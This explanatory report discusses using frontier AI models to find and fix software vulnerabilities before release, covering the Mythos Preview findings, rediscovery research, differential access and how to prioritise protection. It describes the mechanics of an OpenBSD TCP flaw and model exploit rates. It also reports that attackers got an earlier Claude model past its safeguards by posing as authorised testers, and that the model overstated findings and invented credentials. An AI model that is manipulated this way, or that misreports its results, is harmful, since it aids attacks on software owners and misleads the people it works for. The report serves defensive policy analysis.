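# Securing critical software before a frontier AI model is released: the case for it and the choice of what to protect

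## What pre-release hardening is and how it began

Pre-release hardening is the practice of using a new AI model to find and fix flaws in existing software before that model, or one like it, is widely available. It took its present form in April 2026, when the American AI company Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release and gave roughly fifty organisations access so they could search their own code. Mythos Preview was a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. According to Anthropic's announcement of the scheme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

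The head start is the time from defenders' first use of such a capability until attackers can use a similar one. Selective protection means giving some software, organisations or countries this help before others. Both are part of differential access, a broader policy of shaping who can use an AI capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers.

### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw for short, is a defect in software that an attacker can use to do something the software's owner did not permit. The oldest flaw that Anthropic's staff had found with Mythos Preview by April was in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the flaw in enough detail to trace it from its origin.

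In 1998 OpenBSD's developers added selective acknowledgement to their code for TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. Selective acknowledgement lets a receiving machine report which bytes have arrived, for example 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The sender keeps a list of "holes", here the single hole from 11 to 14, and resends only what is missing. The new code checked that the end of each acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start, which was harmless by itself. Because of a second mistake, the program tried to write to a location that no longer existed if one acknowledgement both removed the only hole on the list and called for a new one at the end.

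That required the start of the range to be both at or below the start of the hole and above the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is impossible in ordinary arithmetic. But TCP's sequence numbers are 32-bit integers that wrap round, and OpenBSD compared two of them, *a* and *b*, by testing whether *a* − *b*, read as a signed integer, was negative. This test is reliable only while the two numbers are within 2³¹ of each other. An attacker could place the unchecked start of the range about 2³¹ away from the other two numbers, so that the subtraction overflowed and both conditions came out true. Anyone who could connect to the machine could therefore crash it repeatedly.

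For 27 years, an attacker who noticed the mistake could have exploited it while the software's maker didn't know it existed. Security specialists call such a flaw a zero-day, though some use the word for a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Mythos Preview found this one during about a thousand runs over the code, at a total cost of under $20,000. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that nobody could have picked it out in advance.

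Before a well-meaning finder reports a flaw, someone triages it by checking that it is real, rating its severity and deciding how soon it should be fixed. Anthropic hired outside professionals to validate the most severe findings so that it would not overwhelm maintainers, the people responsible for a piece of software, who in open source are often unpaid volunteers. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder then tells the software's maker privately and publishes the flaw only after it is fixed or a deadline passes, often 90 days. Anthropic may wait up to 45 days more. During these weeks, an attacker can still find the same flaw independently and exploit it, which is more likely if a second model has similar ability.

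The maintainer then writes a patch, a change that removes the flaw. OpenBSD's maintainers had done this by the time of the April announcement. Publishing the patch changes the danger, because it can show attackers where the flaw was. A disclosed flaw usually gets a public identifier, its CVE, and in open-source software anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug", and they measured how well Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits, meaning code that makes use of a vulnerability. They gave it 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write an exploit succeeded. One of the more elaborate exploits took under a day and cost under $2,000. Skilled researchers used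 to need days or weeks for each.

Installing the patch is the last step, and the maintainer does not control it. Every machine without the patch remains vulnerable to an attack that has become easier to build. A programme that produces patches faster than users install them can therefore help attackers for a while, even if every patch is sound.

### Why one skill serves attack and defence

To search for flaws, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and gave Mythos Preview a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and wrote a report with steps to reproduce the fault and a sample exploit. A maintainer needs that report to confirm and repair the fault, but it also gives an attacker almost everything needed to exploit it. Anthropic had not trained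 the model specifically for this work. The ability came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so a developer can't easily build a model that helps maintainers without also helping attackers.

Even writing exploits has a defensive use. In FreeBSD, another operating system, the model found a 17-year-old flaw that a standard protection appeared to keep attackers from exploiting. Only the working exploit showed that the compiler had not applied the protection to that code.

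Anthropic's announcement gave three examples, which differ in how much work it takes to turn the flaw into an attack. The OpenBSD flaw takes almost no further work, since the message that demonstrates it also crashes the machine. The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to process video. Its code from 2003 used the number 65,535 to mark positions that belonged to no "slice" of the picture, and a rewrite in 2010 turned this into a vulnerability. If a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them has the same number as the marker, and the decoder writes outside its allotted memory. Automated tests had run the relevant line five million times without catching the fault. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit, so the discovery led to a repair but would have been of little use to an attacker.

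The Linux kernel falls in between. Mythos Preview found flaws there that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, because the kernel's layered defences blocked it. Starting from an ordinary user account on the machine, however, it gained complete control by chaining two, three or four flaws. One flaw might reveal where the kernel was in memory, and another might let the model alter data there.

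Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at turning flaws into exploits. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times, although the test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised page. Wide release favoured the people doing repairs as long as models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but that gap had now largely closed.

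Attackers were already using AI models. In November 2025, AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025) relayed Anthropic's account of a campaign against about thirty targets, in which an earlier Claude model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the activity. The attackers got the model to cooperate by posing as security professionals doing authorised tests, and an honest tester might have made the same requests. The model was not fully reliable, as it overstated its findings and sometimes invented credentials.

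### What outside tests added

Most of Anthropic's evidence was hard to check in April. Over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so the company could not responsibly describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of documents, which would later prove that it already had the documents in April, but not that their contents were correct.

The British government's AI Security Institute independently tested the model and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one set of tests, capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human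 an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

These results show a model sustaining a long attack. They don't measure how many unknown flaws it can find in the world's best-tested software, which is the subject of Anthropic's headline claim. The conditions also favored the model, which began with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems. Within those limits the finding is solid, and it comes from an institute that has no product to sell.

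In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's May report that a newer version had finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. The institute had by then shortened its estimate of how fast AI cyber capabilities double from eight months to 4.7. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* adds that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, had both advanced well ahead of even that pace. The institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The finding is more worrying for anyone relying on a head start because it includes a second company's model.

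### Holding back, restricting and repairing

Public discussion of these programmes often treats three different measures as one. A developer can hold back a model, so that only a chosen group can use it. It can put the model on general sale but restrict some of its functions through safeguards that block or monitor dangerous uses, such as automatic classifiers that stop a request. Or it can use a model, or help others use one, to repair software. Only repair makes the software safer. If a company withholds a model for six months and nobody fixes anything, the software will still have the same flaws afterwards.

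Repairing software also doesn't require withholding a model. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with commercially available models, because Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere the team looked.

Anthropic's product names add to the confusion. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, so "withheld" and "released" are each only partly accurate descriptions of the model. When Fable's classifiers block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

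Restrictions of this sort can have a large effect. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, five times each. With the safeguards for ordinary users, classifiers blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With the permissions that Anthropic grants to approved attack-simulation teams, the model completed 34. But a developer can enforce such limits only while it controls the model. If it publishes the trained parameters, which makes the model open-weight, anyone can run the model and remove its restrictions.

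### From Project Glasswing to the end of 2026

The ability of AI models to find software vulnerabilities, which is behind these programmes, grew quickly. In October 2025, The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better at spotting security* reported that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 found new vulnerabilities about 5 per cent of the time on a standard test, up from 2 per cent for its predecessor.

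Google had already begun using AI to find and fix software flaws. In 2024 its researchers announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent, had found a flaw in the SQLite database before the faulty code reached an official release. In 2025 the company presented CodeMender, an agent that writes patches. Neither project was part of a delayed model release. Google later joined Anthropic's scheme as a launch partner.

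OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified defenders more permissive models, before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, as CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* points out. Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with up to $100 million in usage credits and a model that Anthropic did not plan to make generally available. In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combined its models and coding tools for defensive work and kept a general-purpose model on sale to the public alongside the restricted ones.

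On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models at this level. About a week later the company nevertheless released Fable 5 to everyone, with restrictions on its use, and Mythos 5 to a limited group, as Poireault (2026) reported in *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*. Either the safeguards had improved very quickly or the company had settled for broad blocking that also hindered some legitimate users. Anthropic's later *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) suggests the second, since it describes Fable 5 as blocking "dual-use cyber work" altogether. Between the release and that later account,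 a US export-control directive interrupted access to both models.

That August announcement also offered business customers limited access to Mythos 5. They could have the model scan code they owned and receive its findings and suggested patches, but they could not instruct it directly.

OpenAI met the same problem with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It then chose to release the model widely but limit the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with other verified defenders to get access later through Daybreak.

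On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams reduced safeguards on Anthropic's less capable models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that all three tiers of the combined programme include a Mythos model. Glasswing had been limited to selected partners, but security teams in general could apply to the combined programme.

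OpenAI and Anthropic introduced stronger models in November under much the same arrangements. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, dated 5 November, introduced a specialised model for finding exploitable flaws and developing fixes. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later. Help Net Security, citing Anthropic's figures, reported that Fable 5.2's cybersecurity classifiers blocked about 60 per cent fewer requests in early testing than the previous version's. In late November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still listed the less restricted version as available only to vetted organisations.

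## Deciding whether to hold a model back and protect some software first

A developer whose new model finds and exploits flaws better than most experts has to decide whether to delay it, and whose software to repair in the meantime. The argument for delaying the model and repairing some software first has four premises:

1. Attackers will soon have a similar capability, whatever the developer does.
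2. Defenders who use the model now can find many of the flaws that attackers would find later.
3. Fixes for those flaws can reach users before the attackers arrive.
4. Skilled people are too few to do this for all software at once, so some software must come first.

Any of the four premises could be true of one piece of software and false of another. The case for delay also depends on how soon attackers will have the capability. If they already have it, withholding the model mainly slows down defenders, and if they are ten years away from it, ordinary maintenance may be enough. Even if all four premises hold, a delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

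### Why a delay can only be temporary

Some writers on AI risk want to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands indefinitely. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* discusses a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to do this by tracking advanced chips, guarding the trained parameters of dangerous models and building in safeguards. Toner accepts that such models could help terrorists cause a catastrophe but thinks indefinite restriction would fail, because matching any fixed level of ability gets rapidly cheaper once somebody has reached it, even though training the best model keeps getting more expensive. A task that at first needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

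Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, real nuclear controls have required treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

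Instead, Toner proposes making full use of what she calls an adaptation buffer, the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. It lasts as long as the gap between frontier models and widely available ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation, to complement efforts to change what AI systems can do.

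An adaptation buffer can start earlier than a head start, because people may foresee a capability before any defender has used it. They can therefore lengthen the buffer either by slowing the capability's spread or by forecasting the capability sooner. Much of the work doesn't require access to the new model. Toner's examples include warning the operators of critical infrastructure, helping them change their practices, and planning how an economy would recover from a large attack. Other examples, such as building new capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers can get them, do require the best models.

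Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might find it extremely hard to change in time. So it is much more certain that attackers will catch up than when they will. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) estimate that open-weight models usually trail the frontier by about eight months, but one developer's decision to withhold a model doesn't stop rivals such as OpenAI from releasing theirs.

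### Whether attackers would find the same flaws

Fixing a flaw hinders an attacker only if the attacker would otherwise have used it. Long before AI models searched code, security researchers were trying to measure how often two parties independently find the same flaw, which they call rediscovery. They studied this because governments keep some flaws secret for spying or police work, and doing so is less dangerous if nobody else is likely to find them.

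The computer-security researcher Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which appeared in a journal in 2005, asked whether a well-meaning finder should disclose a flaw at all. Let *C*pub be the cost of the break-ins that follow once everyone knows about the flaw, and *C*priv the cost of the earlier period, if there is one, when only a few attackers know. Disclosure costs *C*pub for certain, because many users will not install the fix promptly. Silence costs nothing unless somebody rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability *p*. To favour disclosure, Rescorla assumed that the rediscoverer is always an attacker, so that both costs then follow. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

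*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

*p* must be more than one half if private exploitation does as much damage as public exploitation, but only more than one tenth if it does nine times as much.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that people were equally likely to find any of the remaining flaws next. How quickly a program runs out of flaws then determines the chance of rediscovery. If discoveries decline exponentially with a time constant θ, the chance that somebody finds a given flaw within a time *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/θ). With a θ of ten years, that is about 10 per cent in the first year. If discoveries don't decline at all, the supply of flaws is effectively unlimited and *p* is very small.

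Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate at which flaws were discovered, using a public database of vulnerabilities maintained by the US standards agency NIST. He found no clear trend in four operating systems (Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0), which had between 39 and 111 flaws each. He then grouped 1,391 flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them. Among the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than showing that the rate is constant. He acknowledged that individual programs had too few flaws for powerful tests.

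If Rescorla was right, pre-release hardening has a serious problem, because defenders could repair hundreds of flaws without making much difference to what attackers find, and every published fix would help attackers against users who had not installed it. But his estimate depends on the searches being independent. In 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that how often this happens was an open question.

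Researchers later tried to measure how often different people find the same vulnerability. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reviews the attempts that preceded it. In 2005 Andy Ozment counted how often Microsoft credited more than one discoverer in its security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, and found a rate of just under 8 per cent. A simulation by the bug-bounty company HackerOne and researchers at Harvard and MIT gave 9 per cent for immature software and less than 1 per cent for mature, hardened code, though they had not published a formal paper on their method.

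The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, used a small private collection of zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers. Herr and colleagues report that outsiders publicly rediscovered an average of 5.76 per cent of them within a year and less than 1 per cent within 90 days. The security company Flashpoint quotes RAND's press release as giving an average of 6.9 years from private discovery to public disclosure. Ablon's slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* offer two possible explanations for the long lives and low rediscovery rates. Flaws may be so dense that disclosing one gives only modest protection, or they may be hard to find, so that others are unlikely to come across the same one. A hardening programme would be more useful if the second explanation is right, though attackers without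 the new model would then also pose less of a threat.

Herr and colleagues themselves assembled more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. They counted a rediscovery when a second, different party reported a flaw before the public learned of it. For most of the software they used only flaws of high or critical severity. The overall rate was 12.7 per cent, but it varied widely:

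| Software | Flaws | Reported by a second party |
|---|---|---|
| Android, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 (21.9%) |
| Firefox | not broken out here | 14% |
| Chrome, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 (10.8%) |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 (about 3.5%) |

These rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. They also leave out attackers, who don't report what they find. An earlier version of the study, from July, counted some duplicates that Google's own testing system generated, and correcting this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. That version also suggested that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but Herr and colleagues dropped that thought experiment from the revision.

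The timing of rediscoveries is more useful for the AI case. More than 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. People seem to look in the same places at the same time, perhaps because they use the same tools. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it independently within days of each other. Two people running the same AI model on the same code are probably even less independent, so the human figures may be a poor guide to how much their findings will overlap.

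*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Daniel Stenberg, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on how much different models' findings overlap. Curl is a free tool and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Stenberg wrote that in the eight to ten months before Mythos Preview searched the code, other AI tools, including AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had prompted two to three hundred bug fixes and the discovery of probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview then listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one, of low severity, judged another to be an ordinary bug and rejected three as documented behaviour.

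But reports kept coming, which suggests that the earlier tools had missed a good deal. By November the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year. That month, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an Anthropic scanning service reported 45 more. The maintainers accepted five of them, even though they had become stricter about what counted as a vulnerability.

The project fixes what each search finds, so a later search can find only flaws that earlier ones missed or that programmers have since introduced. The continuing finds therefore show that no single search was exhaustive, but not how often two models would have found the same flaw in the same version of the code. Measuring that would require running the models side by side or counting duplicate reports. Stenberg guesses that somebody else would probably have found and reported the 45 if curl had not asked Anthropic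 for the scan. He also notes that as soon as curl announces a fix, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby. Publishing the results thus draws later searches towards the same code, even if the first searches are independent.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a program has 100 flaws. Defenders with early access to the model find 40 and get fixes for 24 of them (60 per cent) to users in time. Attackers later obtain a similar model and find 20.

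If the two searches are independent, the attackers' 20 flaws are a random sample of the 100, so about eight will be among the defenders' 40, and about five will already have a fix. But if both sides use similar models, their finds may overlap more. If 80 per cent of the attackers' flaws, or 16, are among the defenders' 40, and 60 per cent of those have been fixed, about ten of the 20 will already have a fix.

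| | Independent searches | Overlapping searches |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' finds that defenders also found | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Already fixed | about 5 | about 10 |
| Still usable by attackers | about 15 | about 10 |
| Still usable if defenders had fixed all 40 | 12 | 4 |

The same repair work prevents twice as much when the searches overlap. It also helps if the defenders repair more of the flaws they find, but finding more doesn't help by itself. If they found 60 flaws and still fixed only 24, the result in the independent case would be the same as before. Knowing which of their finds the attackers would repeat would help a great deal, because 24 fixes would then be enough to cover all 16 shared flaws in the overlapping case.

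Ten or fifteen remaining flaws may still be enough for an attacker, who often needs only one. In work that Rescorla cites, Ross Anderson argued that finding a single flaw in a large system is much easier than finding all of them. Attacks that need several flaws are easier to disrupt. If an attack depends on three particular flaws and each has a 24 per cent chance of having been fixed, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one has been fixed. The attacker may find a substitute, but in well-defended software, where an attack usually needs a chain of flaws, incomplete repairs help more than the number of fixed flaws suggests.

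### Whether fixes arrive, and who makes them

A finder can report flaws much faster than the people responsible for the software can deal with them. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that developers have to test a patch for conflicts, because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Administrators who install a patch have to test it again while keeping their services running. AI has so far reduced the work of finding flaws much more than the work of fixing them.

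curl shows what this means for a small team. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg reported in late May that security reports were arriving at more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each one, somebody has to check the claim, judge how serious it is, write the patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and write a public advisory. Stenberg was already working about 50 hours a week before the surge, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He expected no significant outside help.

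AI-written patches had not removed the bottleneck by November. Of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner, 41 identified genuine problems, though most were ordinary bugs. Stenberg found a few of the suggested patches almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to study an overlong report and write the fix. One report had the problem backwards, and its patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described. When he wrote his account, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

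The volume of reports has also changed how curl discloses flaws. On 26 October the project began handling low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public while still working on the fixes. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, but the maintainers were at their limit and needed others to share the work. Giving more people a better model can thus shorten the period of secrecy that coordinated disclosure depends on. Curl still keeps reports of serious flaws private. As of May, when Stenberg was writing, it had not confirmed a high-severity flaw since October 2023.

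Scarce labour is a good reason to protect some software first, but it doesn't by itself justify restricting a model. curl is short of maintainers who know the code, and another scan can't replace them. Stenberg asked companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers. Ee and Kraprayoon list talent, funding and institutional capacity as necessary complements to access. An AI developer could pay for repairs to the most important software first while still selling the model to everyone. Restricting access makes sense only if the extra time lets people make more repairs or prevents an attack before the repairs are done.

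### How much to restrict

Ee and Kraprayoon trace the term "differential access" to a report they published with colleagues in May 2025, almost a year before Project Glasswing. The report describes three approaches, each of which gradually gives way to the next as a model becomes more dangerous.

*Promoting access* means spreading a capability widely and helping defenders adopt it, for example with funding or early access. This suits weaker capabilities and those that open-weight models already match, since restricting them would hinder defenders more than attackers. *Managing access* means giving different users different permissions. Major software suppliers might get a model with minimal safeguards. Smaller trusted security firms might be able to produce a sample exploit but not a detailed plan for attacking a chosen target, while everyone else would get the ordinary safeguards. *Denying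 by default* means giving a capability only to a very small group, or in the extreme case only to the developer and governments. The report reserves this for the most dangerous systems, such as one that gives criminals the abilities of a state or finds and exploits flaws so quickly that ordinary disclosure no longer works.

The developer first measures the model's skill on a scale that runs from no cybersecurity ability to that of a well-resourced state. If the model is better at some kinds of task than others, the higher score determines how much caution it needs. The developer then decides what it wants to protect, and assesses possible recipients by how much damage an attack on them would cause and whether they can use the model safely and well. It chooses an approach and works out the technical controls only after these steps. It should also consider what others could build on the model,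 since additional tools and training can make it much more capable at modest cost.

The 2025 report gives a small coalition of major software suppliers as an example of managed access. Ee and Kraprayoon note that three of the organisations they had suggested, Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, later joined Glasswing. But the public had no access to Mythos Preview in April, which is closer to denying by default. The three-tier programme that replaced Glasswing in October fits managed access better. The report also suggests that the owner of a very dangerous system could run it for other organisations and give them only the results. Anthropic's August scanning offer to business customers worked similarly.

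Each step towards restriction also harms defenders. States and criminals may steal a model, develop their own or use an open-weight one, while most defenders have nothing comparable. The 2025 report calls this an "offensive overhang". It also warns that strict vetting favours rich organisations over schools, hospitals and water utilities that attackers already target. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore now stress promotion more than restriction. They compare access limits to a pandemic lockdown, which provides time but must be followed by a vaccine. In their view, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had presented a concrete plan by June 2026 for using access to protect the organisations that most needed protection.

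### Objections and replies

Stenberg doubts that the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed. In May he called the excitement over Mythos Preview "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found flaws at a notably more advanced level than earlier tools. He had to check the findings, so his judgement is well informed, but he limited it to one project, curl. Its developers had spent decades improving the code and had already fixed many of the easier bugs with the help of earlier AI tools. His results are good evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview would find serious flaws everywhere, but weaker evidence about its ability to exploit them, a different skill that the AI Security Institute's attack simulations tested.

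Withholding the newest model may achieve little if cheaper public models find the same flaws. Stenberg thinks all modern models are good at this and that anyone with time can now find security problems. By autumn, every one of the hundreds of recent vulnerability reports to curl involved AI in some way. Since attackers can use the same public models, this weakens the case for a delay and strengthens the case for repair. Stenberg warns that projects that don't scan their code leave the flaws for attackers to find.

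The remaining case for a delay rests on a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities, because the ability to find them is a weak justification on its own. In Anthropic's Firefox tests, Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor at exploiting them. If that gap is typical, withholding the model denies attackers a capability that public models don't yet provide. Before restricting access, a developer should therefore compare its model with public ones on both skills.

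Outsiders have trouble making that comparison. Ee and Kraprayoon list reduced transparency as a drawback of managed access, because it makes claims like Anthropic's hard to verify. Even Stenberg, whom the programme had offered access, never used the model himself. He signed a contract and waited for weeks, and then somebody else ran the scan and sent him the report. Some secrecy is unavoidable while flaws remain unpatched. But a developer can let an independent institute test the model before release, publish its own findings once fixes are available, and report how many claimed flaws maintainers rejected, which would have been informative in curl's case. Until it does, the public has to trust much of the justification given by a company that gains publicity from the restricted release.

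Delay also keeps a general-purpose model from people who want it for medicine, science or ordinary programming. Ee and Kraprayoon accept that this could hold up life-saving innovations. The developer can reduce the loss by restricting only the cybersecurity functions, as Anthropic and OpenAI later did, but the classifiers that enforce the restriction also block some defenders' legitimate requests. Whether this is better than withholding the whole model depends on how reliable the safeguards are. Anthropic therefore had a stronger reason to delay the whole model in April than it would have had a few months later, when safeguards were more reliable.

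Finally, protecting some software may push attackers towards the rest. Ee and Kraprayoon describe hospitals, utilities and port authorities that have survived with weak security partly because skilled human attackers were scarce and looked elsewhere. Cheap AI attacks threaten these organisations anyway, but protecting larger targets would give attackers another reason to turn to them. Choosing to protect software that many organisations share reduces this problem. A hospital benefits from a repaired operating system or browser even if it was never given access to a model, and fixing a flaw in a common library prevents attackers from using it against many targets.

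That reply doesn't cover the specialised software in a hospital or water plant, or organisations that are slow to install patches. The slow organisations may end up worse off, because they bear most of what Rescorla calls *C*pub, which is likely to rise as AI models make it easier to turn a published fix into an exploit. If defenders find a flaw that no attacker would have found, publishing the fix creates a new danger for everyone who hasn't installed it, and those who have may be no safer than before.

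## Choosing which software to protect first

Scanning code with an AI model is cheap enough that defenders hardly have to choose what to scan. By May 2026, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview to scan thousands of open-source projects. Choosing what to protect first therefore mostly means deciding which projects' flaws people should check and fix first.

A priority list may include programs (such as a browser), organisations (such as a hospital) or services (such as a city's water supply). Lists of different kinds are hard to compare because an organisation runs hundreds of programs, and the same program may run in every organisation listed.

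### Six ways to measure importance

The number of users shows how many people or machines a flaw could reach. Companies can count accounts or activated devices, but for open-source software the figures mostly come from downloads. *The mismeasure of open source* (2026), an essay on attempts to rank projects, explains why download counts are misleading. On npm and PyPI, the main collections of JavaScript and Python packages, most downloads come from automated systems that reinstall a package whenever a programmer changes something. Operating systems include libraries written in C, and programmers copy them into other programs, but nobody reports the total number of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, once found it listed at ten thousand downloads a year, although it has billions of installations. Rankings often record a missing figure as zero, which can make a widely used program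 appear unused.

Harm is what a failure does to the people it reaches, and governments estimate it from scenarios. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the main US programme for ranking infrastructure sets thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and effects on national security. State governments nominate the sites, and several said they lacked the expertise to model the failure of a complex system. The thresholds also suit sudden disasters better than a slow theft of medical records, which can do great harm without forcing anyone to evacuate.

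Counting the programs that depend on a piece of software captures users who have never heard of it, mainly through indirect dependence. Only 0.5 per cent of the packages in Maven, a large Java collection, directly use a small library called hamcrest-core. But Pfeiffer, in *Identifying Critical Projects via PageRank and Truck Factor*, found that 18 per cent use it either directly or through one other package, and 34 per cent within three steps. Researchers get these figures from the files in which programmers list the packages they need. C programmers rarely write such files, so a C compression library inside every browser may appear to have a few dozen dependents, while a JavaScript helper that pads text has tens of thousands. The counts also miss dependencies between languages. Python relies on C libraries such as OpenSSL, but Pfeiffer's data do not connect Python packages to them.

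Exposure is how easily an attacker can reach the software. Firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network are highly exposed because they face the internet and often have broad access to what lies behind them. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a report by the security company Mandiant that the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in such devices. Records of past attacks are useful, but they show only where human attackers chose to spend their time, and inexpensive AI attacks may reach targets those attackers ignored. A program's number of CVEs is a worse guide because it depends on how much researchers have studied the program. OpenSSL and the Linux kernel have hundreds because researchers study them constantly, while a neglected program may have none.

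Exposure also varies within a program. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), which models the effects of finding flaws faster, therefore recommends that defenders rank flaws by severity and also by whether attackers can reach the faulty code, whether an exploit exists and how central the affected system is to others.

Failures differ in how long recovery takes. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that operators might restore a well-protected power grid within hours, while a damaged bridge, rail line or water plant could take days. Operators can estimate recovery times from past breakdowns and emergency drills, but those estimates may be too optimistic for a cyberattack, which can hit many sites at once and leave them competing for the same engineers and spare parts.

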